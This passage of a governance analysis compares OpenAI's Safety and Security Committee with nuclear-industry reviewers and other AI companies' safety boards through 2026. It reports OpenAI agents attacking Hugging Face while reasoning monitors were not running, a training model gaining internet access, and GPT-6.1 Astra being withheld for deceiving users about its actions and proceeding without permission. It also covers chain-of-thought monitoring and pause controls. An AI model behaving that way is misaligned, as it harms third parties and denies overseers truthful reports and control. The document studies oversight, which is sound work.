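American nuclear plants have both a confidential reviewer and a public one. The companies that run the reactors founded the confidential one, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant roughly every two years, watch people at work and give the plant a rating. INPO keeps the reports confidential so that employees will speak freely and reviewers will write bluntly.

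INPO's advice influences nuclear plants because people with power over them see it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so competitors want each other to be safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, can read INPO's evaluations too. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold some INPO reports from a campaign group that had requested them, partly because INPO might otherwise stop sharing them.

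At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, private pressure had its greatest effect after a regulator had acted publicly. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the problems fixed. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board of directors, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988.

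The public reviewer is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who advise the commission. Its reports became public after a dispute that began in 1956, when the committee told the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that there was too little information to be confident that a proposed reactor near Detroit would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission approved construction anyway and resisted releasing the committee's report. Members of Congress were furious, and in 1957 Congress established the committee in law and required its reports on reactor licences to be public, except for classified material.

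This is the closest precedent for a dispute over an AI safety committee's advice, because the body that received the warning also wanted the project to go ahead. Publicity has not made the reactor committee unanimous. Members who disagree with a letter can attach comments, and some do so under their own names. That is encouraging, though nobody can know what else they would have written in private.

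INPO needs control room staff to admit mistakes, so confidentiality matters a lot to its work. The reactor committee, by contrast, judges the case for a licence that a company has prepared for an outside audience. An AI company's internal incident reviews resemble INPO's work, while a committee's verdict on a finished model is more like the reactor committee's reviews.

### What could stay private

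The simplest compromise is to publish a committee's conclusions and keep its deliberations private. The Bank of England does something similar with its interest rate committee. Members argue freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing only the second day's transcripts, after a delay of eight years. Hansen and colleagues think this keeps most of the benefit of preparation without stifling debate. A safety committee could likewise publish its recommendations without saying who proposed or opposed them. Members might still soften a recommendation to avoid a public refusal, but the doubter in Prat's example could speak freely to her colleagues.

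Delaying publication protects secrets better than it protects candour. The changes Hansen and colleagues measured at the Fed occurred even though the transcripts would stay private for five years. Five years would also be far too long for AI companies, which replace their models within months. A company could instead withhold the details of a weakness until it had fixed the problem or a set deadline had passed. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, generally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes. Prat's argument also supports delay, because he thinks governments should generally release advice only once people can begin to judge the results. Under that rule, though, the public would learn of advice to postpone a launch only after the model was in use.

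Redaction deals with the security problem more precisely than withholding whole reports. The 1957 law let officials withhold classified material from the reactor committee's reports, but not the reports themselves. If a committee advised an AI company to "delay the release until the safeguards hold in long conversations", the company could publish that as "delay the release until the company has fixed a weakness in its safeguards". The rules would have to forbid removing text because it is embarrassing, and someone other than the executives who received the advice should apply them.

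A company could give a regulator the full text of the remaining material. California's attorney general can already question OpenAI's managers every quarter, so sending his office the Safety and Security Committee's recommendations would be a fairly small step. This would preserve secrets and let someone outside the company compare the advice with what the company did. The regulator would need staff who understood the advice and a legal right to keep it confidential. Access to the advice is not enough, however, if the regulator also wants the launch. The Atomic Energy Commission had its committee's full report in 1956 and went ahead regardless.

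## Whether OpenAI's committee has changed decisions

OpenAI keeps the SSC's advice and minutes private, so outsiders have to piece together what the committee has done from court testimony, company announcements and news reports. The best evidence is testimony by the committee's chair that the SSC twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Public accounts of the larger decisions of 2026, including the release of a model that OpenAI rated Critical, mostly attribute them to the company and leave the committee's role unclear.

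### The o1 review

The first model the SSC is known to have reviewed was o1, which OpenAI trained to reason through a problem before answering. In its September 2024 update, OpenAI wrote that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment for the o1 release. OpenAI did not disclose what either body concluded or whether either asked for changes. It also promised the SSC regular reports on the assessments of later models and on monitoring after release.

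The o1 review provides little evidence about the committee's power. The nonprofit's directors had expanded the committee's authority only the day before the announcement, so the committee was almost certainly an advisory body when it reviewed o1, and Altman may still have been a member.

About a year later, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (*Who is Zico Kolter?*, published in The Independent). He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

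### Kolter's testimony

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, which had also ended up delaying the model. He said that nobody had pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial from the courtroom for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

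Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the SSC has affected when OpenAI released some of its models. He was describing events he took part in, and he risked a perjury charge if he lied. However, he was describing his own committee's work, and OpenAI stood to benefit from testimony that its nonprofit was supervising the business. Nobody has published minutes or letters from the time that would confirm his account.

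Neither source names the two models, and Not For Private Gain says it lacks details about when and why the committee used its powers. The length of the delays matters, but Kolter's count would not distinguish a three-day delay while staff finished a report from a three-month delay while they rebuilt a safeguard. The number of models the SSC has reviewed is also unknown, so nobody can work out how often it objects.

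The word "requested" leaves some doubt about who made the final decision. Under the agreement with California, the SSC can require a delay, so a request from it may work as well as an order. The lack of pushback is consistent with this, but also with requests so modest that executives had no reason to resist them.

The requests for more data may be more important than the two formal delays. They suggest that the members studied what OpenAI gave them and noticed gaps. That is useful work for a small committee with no known staff of its own. By comparison, about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Kolter's testimony. But a request for data changes only the release date unless the answer leads someone to change the model or its safeguards.

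Kolter's testimony also weakens the case for keeping so much confidential. In late 2025 he would not say whether the committee had ever intervened, but six months later, in open court, he gave the number of formal requests, a figure that seems unlikely to help an attacker.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Kolter testified two months before the committee's hardest test, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI later called a "warning shot".

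Employees seem to have made the important decisions before the attack, and it is still unknown whether they warned the SSC. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that its automated monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI ran the tests "without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but that allegation does not establish what the committee knew.

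The SSC could not have learned promptly that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack, because OpenAI's staff took about a week to realise it themselves, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and said that the SSC would oversee the investigation. The committee presumably knew by then, though no public source gives the date it found out.

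On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation the same day. The SSC's contribution to either is unclear. Overseeing an investigation can mean choosing the investigators and questioning the people involved, or only reading the final report. An OpenAI employee, Tomek Korbak, handled day-to-day contact with METR, which is normal but doesn't show what the committee itself did.

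### The pauses and the release of Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company said that stricter security had already caused significant costs and delays to its research.

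These were real sacrifices, but Help Net Security attributes them to OpenAI as a company. The SSC may have demanded them, approved them or only heard about them afterwards.

The new monitoring rules show why a board committee has trouble influencing training directly. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By November, the company could stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Part-time directors can't decide that quickly, but they can set the rules in advance, check afterwards whether staff followed them, or refuse to let training restart.

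OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, designated Astra Critical on 1 September, and released it within days. The company had intended to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, because the existing version did not specify the safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising these safeguards. OpenAI did announce many of its new controls before the launch, but the framework gave the SSC no agreed standard for judging them.

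Astra also involved a safety trade-off that a committee should have examined. Researchers can sometimes catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's overseers by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions a drop in how well people could monitor this reasoning in "Astra-class models". Korbak had worked on finding the cause. If the SSC considered the drop before the release, its members must have decided that the other safeguards made up for it or that the loss was acceptable. If nobody told them, they reviewed the model without knowing one of the main reasons for concern.

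Not For Private Gain's review, from around the time of the launch, mentions no SSC decision on Astra. How much responsibility the committee's members bear depends partly on whether OpenAI needed their consent to launch. The contract between the nonprofit and the business would show this, but it is unpublished.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September, according to IT之家's summary of the company's account. About a week after the incident, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models affected by the pause.

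Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the explanation Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing.

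Management therefore appears to have made the decision on advice from its own researchers. Mowshowitz thought withholding the model hurt OpenAI commercially by leaving Anthropic, its main rival, in a strong position. But the case provides little evidence about whether the SSC would overrule management, because management had its own reason not to release the model. Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users.

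The November release of GPT-6.2 Astra would have been a better test, because by then management wanted to launch. Bloomberg (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the new version as its most capable for complex professional work, nearly two months after it scrapped the previous one. The report does not mention the SSC, so readers can't tell whether the committee checked that OpenAI had fixed the two problems Jain described, or what evidence it would have required.

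OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) did mention the committee that month, in a general description of the company's process. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. Decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with the management-level Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the SSC. This wording does not commit OpenAI to sending any particular decision to the SSC, and it gives no threshold for doing so. OpenAI may only have meant that routine decisions don't need to go to directors, which would be sensible.

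### Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September, days after the release of Astra. In the statement Raj quotes, he wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

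*OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, says Christiano's appointment looked more like public relations than good governance because it came during an uproar over safety. Public relations may explain the timing of the nonprofit board's decision, but it doesn't make Christiano less useful, because he has the same vote as any other director.

There is no public evidence yet that his appointment to the SSC has changed a decision. Within three weeks of his arrival, OpenAI had stopped training its strongest models for a second time and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. However, the company gave specific reasons for both decisions and had already paused training in August, before he joined.

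### The researchers' letter

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, addressed their October letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another body, the Mission Advisory Council. Much of it was safety advice:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to let independent assessors work inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to back out.
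- OpenAI and its competitors should not adopt designs that make models' reasoning harder to monitor, as long as safety depends on that monitoring.
- OpenAI should publicly support employees who raise concerns or work with outside safety groups, and should set clear rules for such work.

Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree to preserve monitoring and, according to the letter, had discussed this with board members and senior executives. If so, at least some directors knew about the problem before the dismissals, though the letter doesn't identify them as members of the SSC.

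OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that Financial Express reproduces. They said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. They agreed that preserving monitoring would require a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, but did not accept the researchers' proposed limit on new designs. On the third recommendation, they said debate was already welcome but offered no new rules for working with outside groups.

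The researchers had addressed their complaint about management to the people who oversee it, but managers answered publicly. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang said leaders were claiming to "strongly agree" with the letter, and that she warned remaining employees they could be next. Neither Engadget nor Financial Express reports a response from the SSC. The committee may have looked into the dismissals privately, and there are good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. But it could have confirmed that it had received the letter, or told employees how to reach its members safely, without discussing anyone's case.

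OpenAI carried out the first recommendation in November by naming four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. This does not show that the letter led OpenAI to name them, because Altman had already promised such access on 12 September, before the dismissals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the arrangement to a commitment in an agreement with the White House.

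### The missing documents

Two documents could fill some of these gaps. The first is the annual public report on progress toward its mission that OpenAI promised California. OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. Not For Private Gain found that none had appeared by early September 2026, and none had come to light by mid-November, though OpenAI may have published one without attracting attention.

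The coalition had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when and why the SSC delayed models, what part it played in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, and how the company kept it informed of incidents. It also wanted to know whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. That question reflects continuing uncertainty about the committee's remit, since OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions that need the SSC's approval.

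The second document is a revised Preparedness Framework. The latest known version is still the one OpenAI published in April 2025. OpenAI committed to review it at least once a year and may have done so without changing it. The text is out of date, however, since it describes neither the split between the nonprofit and the business nor the SSC's power to require safeguards. When OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance in May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

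In August, OpenAI said it would update the framework to reflect its new safeguards. In late September it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That may or may not be the same framework. A revised version would show whether the committee now has a defined role before and during training, or only at launch.

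### Why two formal requests are hard to interpret

Two formal requests in about 20 months may seem few given how often OpenAI releases models. That number alone doesn't show whether executives fear the committee or ignore it.

Suppose a company develops a model with a serious weakness. Fixing the weakness before the committee's review delays the launch by one month. If executives don't fix it and the committee stops the model, the launch is delayed by four months. Executives who care only about speed will fix the weakness first if they think the committee is more than 25 percent likely to stop the model, because the expected delay from not fixing it is then longer than a month.

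| Chance that the committee stops a weak model | What the executives do | Models stopped | Weak models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Fix nothing | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | Fix nothing | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | Fix all ten first | 0 | 0 |

Neither the useless committee nor the excellent one stops any models. The committee that stops two is much closer to the useless one, since it lets eight weak models through. Real executives make mistakes, so a strict committee would also have to stop a model occasionally. So Kolter's two requests could come from a committee that executives take very seriously, or from one that catches only a few of the problems.

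The delays caused by data requests slightly favour the first explanation, because they show that the committee affected launches before its final review. Internal emails and draft reports would be better evidence, since they would probably show whether staff regularly strengthened safeguards because they expected the committee's questions.

The events of 2026 are also consistent with the committee having more influence over launches than over testing. The worst failure happened during testing, and management withheld a flawed model before launch, but two events are too few to confirm the pattern.

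The table shows the public record up to November 2026. "None reported" means the sources named in that row attribute no action to the SSC, which may still have acted in private.

| Event | Documented SSC action | Source | What is not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of o1, September 2024 | Reviewed the safety assessment, as did the full board | OpenAI | What it concluded or advised |
| Formal requests for delay, before May 2026 | Made two | Not For Private Gain; Lopatto and Field | Which models, for how long, why, and what changed |
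| Requests for more data, before May 2026 | Delayed other models | Not For Private Gain | How many, and whether the data led to new safeguards |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | OpenAI said it would oversee the investigation | Not For Private Gain | What it knew before the attack, and what it did in the investigation |
| Pauses in training, August and September 2026 | None reported; the company announced both | Help Net Security; IT之家 | Whether it asked for the pauses or approved the restarts |
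| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None reported | Not For Private Gain | Whether it approved the launch, and on what evidence |
| Christiano's appointment, September 2026 | Gained a member | Raj | Whether he has changed any decision |
| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None reported; management explained the decision | Mowshowitz; Bloomberg | Whether executives expected it to object |
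| Researchers' letter, October 2026 | None reported; research leaders replied | Financial Express; Engadget | Whether it investigated or replied privately |
| Release of GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | None reported | Bloomberg | Whether it checked that OpenAI had fixed the earlier problems |

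## Safety boards at other AI and technology companies

Anthropic publishes much more of its reasoning about risk than OpenAI does, but its executives normally make the decisions and tell the board afterwards. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI also leave most decisions to managers under their published policies. Five questions help compare the companies: who advises, who decides, whether the board must see the advice, what the company publishes, and what happened when safety conflicted with business.

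### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model and some that only employees use. It explains what harm the models could do, how well the safeguards work, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic prepares it in four steps:

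1. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve the report. They also make the final decision on any plans to develop or release models that depend on it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

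The fourth step partly solves the problem of executives telling directors only what they want to hear, by also giving directors the employees' criticism. But the directors receive it after the executives have decided, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to hold back the report, or a model, until the directors have read it.

Risk Reports also don't coincide with launches. Suppose Anthropic published one in January and released a significantly more capable model in March. It would have to publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but the four steps apply only to Risk Reports, so the directors might not see the March analysis before the public does. The Trust would probably hear about the model in its regular briefings.

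### When the directors must approve

The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Suppose a model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1.9 percent, the risk from rival models alone, to 2 percent. Executives who thought 2 percent acceptable could approve the report themselves. If they thought it too high but went ahead because their model added only 0.1 percentage points, they would need the consent of the board and the Trust.

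Requiring consent makes sense here, because "someone else will do it anyway" is a convenient argument for a company in a race. However, the executives are the first to judge how much they relied on it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a research group's analysis, describes the consent rule as applying when a decision rests partly on marginal risk. Under the current text, partial reliance requires Anthropic to analyse its competitors in the report. Consent is required only when marginal risk plays a "major role", so executives can rely on the argument to some extent and still decide alone.

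OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally has broader power, because it can halt a release for any safety reason. Anthropic also has no equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes only the usual balancing duty in a public benefit corporation.

### What staff and outsiders see

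Anthropic can redact a Risk Report for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, among others, but it must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. The contents page of the first report, from February 2026, lists an entire appendix as redacted. The public also doesn't see the internal feedback, including employees' objections.

Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular security clearance received the full report. Now at least 200 employees do, and other staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and to the sensitivity of some of the material. It had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so 200 is about 4 percent of its staff.

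Anthropic employees can anonymously report breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and at least one director receives any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those that Anthropic couldn't substantiate. Employees can therefore report breaches without going through their managers, but the board may not learn of an incident this way if it doesn't breach the policy.

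Anthropic must commission an outside review of a report when two conditions are met. First, the report covers a model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or one linked to a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research. Second, the public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusion. GovAI calls the first condition "a very high bar".

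In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) let the Trust request an outside review in other cases and approve the reviewers. A reviewer gets a nearly complete report and has 30 days to comment publicly on the reasoning, the risks and the redactions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish any disagreement that doesn't reveal confidential information. But a review that the Trust requests can be private, and the board may finish its own review before the outside reviewers finish theirs. Anthropic says it is trying to have the outside review finish first.

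Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. This shows that an outside evaluator can criticise Anthropic's work publicly, but not what Anthropic would do if the evaluator thought a model was too dangerous to release. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also contains a review by Claude, which is hard to count as independent.

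About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. In 2024, the company admitted several lapses, none of which an outsider had found. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal. The lapses were small, but Anthropic's account of them is more specific than anything OpenAI has published about its committee's work.

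### The Trust's powers in the stock-market filing

Anthropic created the Trust to keep commercial pressure from displacing its mission. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's committee, was an early trustee.

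According to the October 2026 filing, the Trust generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It has no direct power over models or executives. In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust could not remove the chief executive (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people who would overrule Amodei, which could take longer than the launch itself.

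The Trust's majority is also less secure than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a seven-seat board. The Trust elects three directors by itself, and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control. Head Topics is a news aggregator, but Mowshowitz, who read the filing, also calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the rest.

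If the Trust's three directors wanted to stop a launch and the three elected by shareholders wanted to proceed, the seventh director would decide, and the Trust could not replace that director on its own. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee but exempt companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's power over the board, so the Trust, which is supposed to check the founders, has made it possible for one of them to help choose the directors.

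The seven founders will also hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including electing the directors the Trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four can decide its vote. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. An earlier forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

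An override is sensible because trustees can make mistakes too, and OpenAI's crisis in 2023 showed what can happen when a small board acts without the support of staff or investors. But founders and their employees are poor judges of whether the founders are moving too fast. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Head Topics that the Trust could hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point.

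The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither has the technical background of Kolter or Christiano at OpenAI. The governance section of the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention the committee, so it gives the members no defined role in deciding whether to release a model.

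### When safety cost Anthropic money

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, publicly questioned Anthropic's commitment to safety in the autumn of 2026. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that included delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive. They are good evidence that Anthropic's managers will sometimes give up revenue, but the list doesn't show whether the board or the Trust influenced any of the decisions.

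Anthropic had committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, replaced this with plans that the company expects to carry out by itself and recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. Its firmest remaining commitments to delay apply when it has a clear lead, or when all its leading competitors have strong safeguards.

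That argument could be right, and a careful trustee might accept it. But a company would also make it if its promises had become too burdensome. Under the current rules, the board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust. The published policy gives Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite but not the Trust's advice, so readers can't tell whether the trustees thought the rewrite was necessary.

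Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with commentary from the Trust's trustees, and the company plans to publish the report every year. The trustees could use their commentary to explain what they advised and whether the company agreed.

Going public will put more pressure on all these arrangements. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the filing's warning that Anthropic's structure may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests. Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to automate AI research, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do so. If he is right, Anthropic's commercial success depends on crossing the threshold at which its strictest rules begin to apply.

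### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on councils of managers. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* required staff to write a response plan when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability, and then to get the plan approved by one of these councils or a Google-wide compliance council.

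That gives the councils more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. But their members work for the company, and the framework didn't require them to send their findings to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent. In September 2025 Google extended its safety reviews from public launches to large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research, which would cover some of the danger that arises before a release.

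An older DeepMind body, the Institutional Review Committee, oversaw the laboratory's human rights policy. Schuett and colleagues credit it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is a useful example of internal review, but Google gave its predictions away, so the committee didn't have to restrict a major source of revenue.

Commercial pressure was greater in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual document describing its safety tests. Google called the release experimental and published the document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking an international commitment to transparency. Google denied the accusation. Nobody outside the company could tell whether either council had objected to the timing, because Google doesn't publish the councils'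 advice.

### Microsoft and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. Despite its name, it was a management body with members from both companies. Microsoft also had an advisory committee on AI ethics, called AETHER. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, senior executives receive a powerful model's test results and a recommendation, then decide whether to deploy it.

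In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It then acknowledged that some of the results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though the board later approved it. Microsoft's correction is strong evidence because it went against the company's interests.

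OpenAI's directors learned about the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, according to *The Optimist* (2025), journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman. Nobody had mentioned the missing approval in the meeting. No rule required anyone to tell the directors when the joint board's review had not taken place.

The joint board's approval was also only a procedural requirement, and nothing technical stopped Microsoft from running the model without it. A company could make such an approval much harder to skip by requiring the committee's recorded consent before engineers can give a model to any outside user, including small test groups.

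### Meta and xAI

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, divides dangerous models into two groups. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta stops developing it. If a model would make a catastrophe significantly easier, Meta withholds it until safeguards lower the risk. Researchers inside and outside the company contribute to the assessment, and senior managers decide. The framework doesn't name these managers or require the directors to vote. Meta's Oversight Board has no role in releasing models.

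In January 2026, Reuters reported that, according to documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, Meta's safety staff had warned that the company's AI companions could have sexual conversations, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had approved minors' access to them anyway. Meta replied that the state had picked documents selectively. Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes, so directors who sided with the safety staff would have had to oppose the person who can replace them.

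xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives the least information about who decides. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it planned to make particular employees, whom it called risk owners, responsible for particular dangers. It didn't describe a safety committee or a vote by directors. The company had released its Grok 4 model the previous month without a safety report, and published one only after researchers at other companies criticised the omission.

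In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, CNN reported that Musk had earlier complained to staff about restrictions on the image generator. CNN relied on an unnamed source, so this evidence is weaker than the court documents about Meta. xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, whose stock-market listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times. An adviser at xAI would therefore probably have to convince Musk himself.

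### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, created an outside AI ethics board in 2018 and allowed it to publish reports. The first, in June 2019, advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras because the technology was unreliable and worked less well on some groups. Axon agreed not to sell cameras with facial recognition, at least for the time being, although the board's advice was not binding.

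Axon's relationship with the board broke down over drones armed with Tasers. In the spring of 2022, a majority of the members advised Axon against even a small police trial of them. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Schuett and colleagues note that Axon hadn't consulted the board about the plan. The members publicly objected, Axon paused the project within days, and nine of the 11 members resigned.

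Members of Axon's board could object quickly because they were free to speak. Their opposition probably contributed to the pause, though many other people also criticised the plan. It also led to the end of the board, which Axon replaced with a council that reviews only a limited number of products and concentrates on racial equity.

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise faces. Barry Friedman, the former chair of Axon's ethics board, told the Associated Press that he was worried about the lack of public debate and outside testing. Axon said the technology had improved. The board's advice was still public after the members who wrote it had left, so readers could compare the trial with the advice Axon had accepted in 2019 and judge whether the company had addressed the board's reasons.

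### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind's health unit had a panel of independent reviewers from 2016. The unit developed Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient's kidneys might be failing. The app used the records of about 1.6 million patients of the Royal Free hospitals in London. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the hospitals had broken the law by sharing those records. The reviewers published their first annual report two days later.

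In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers noted that the unit's promises depended on its independence from its parent company, and suggested that it find a firmer way to guarantee that independence. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. The panel closed because DeepMind considered it unsuitable for an international business.

The reviewers had correctly identified the weakness, and their report gave critics a written standard to judge the move by. The report didn't prevent the move, because the company controlled both the unit and the panel. Published advice is far more useful when the advisers can count on still being in place a year later to follow up. The Oversight Board has been able to keep following up on its recommendations partly because a trust holds its money.

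### Google's council of 2019

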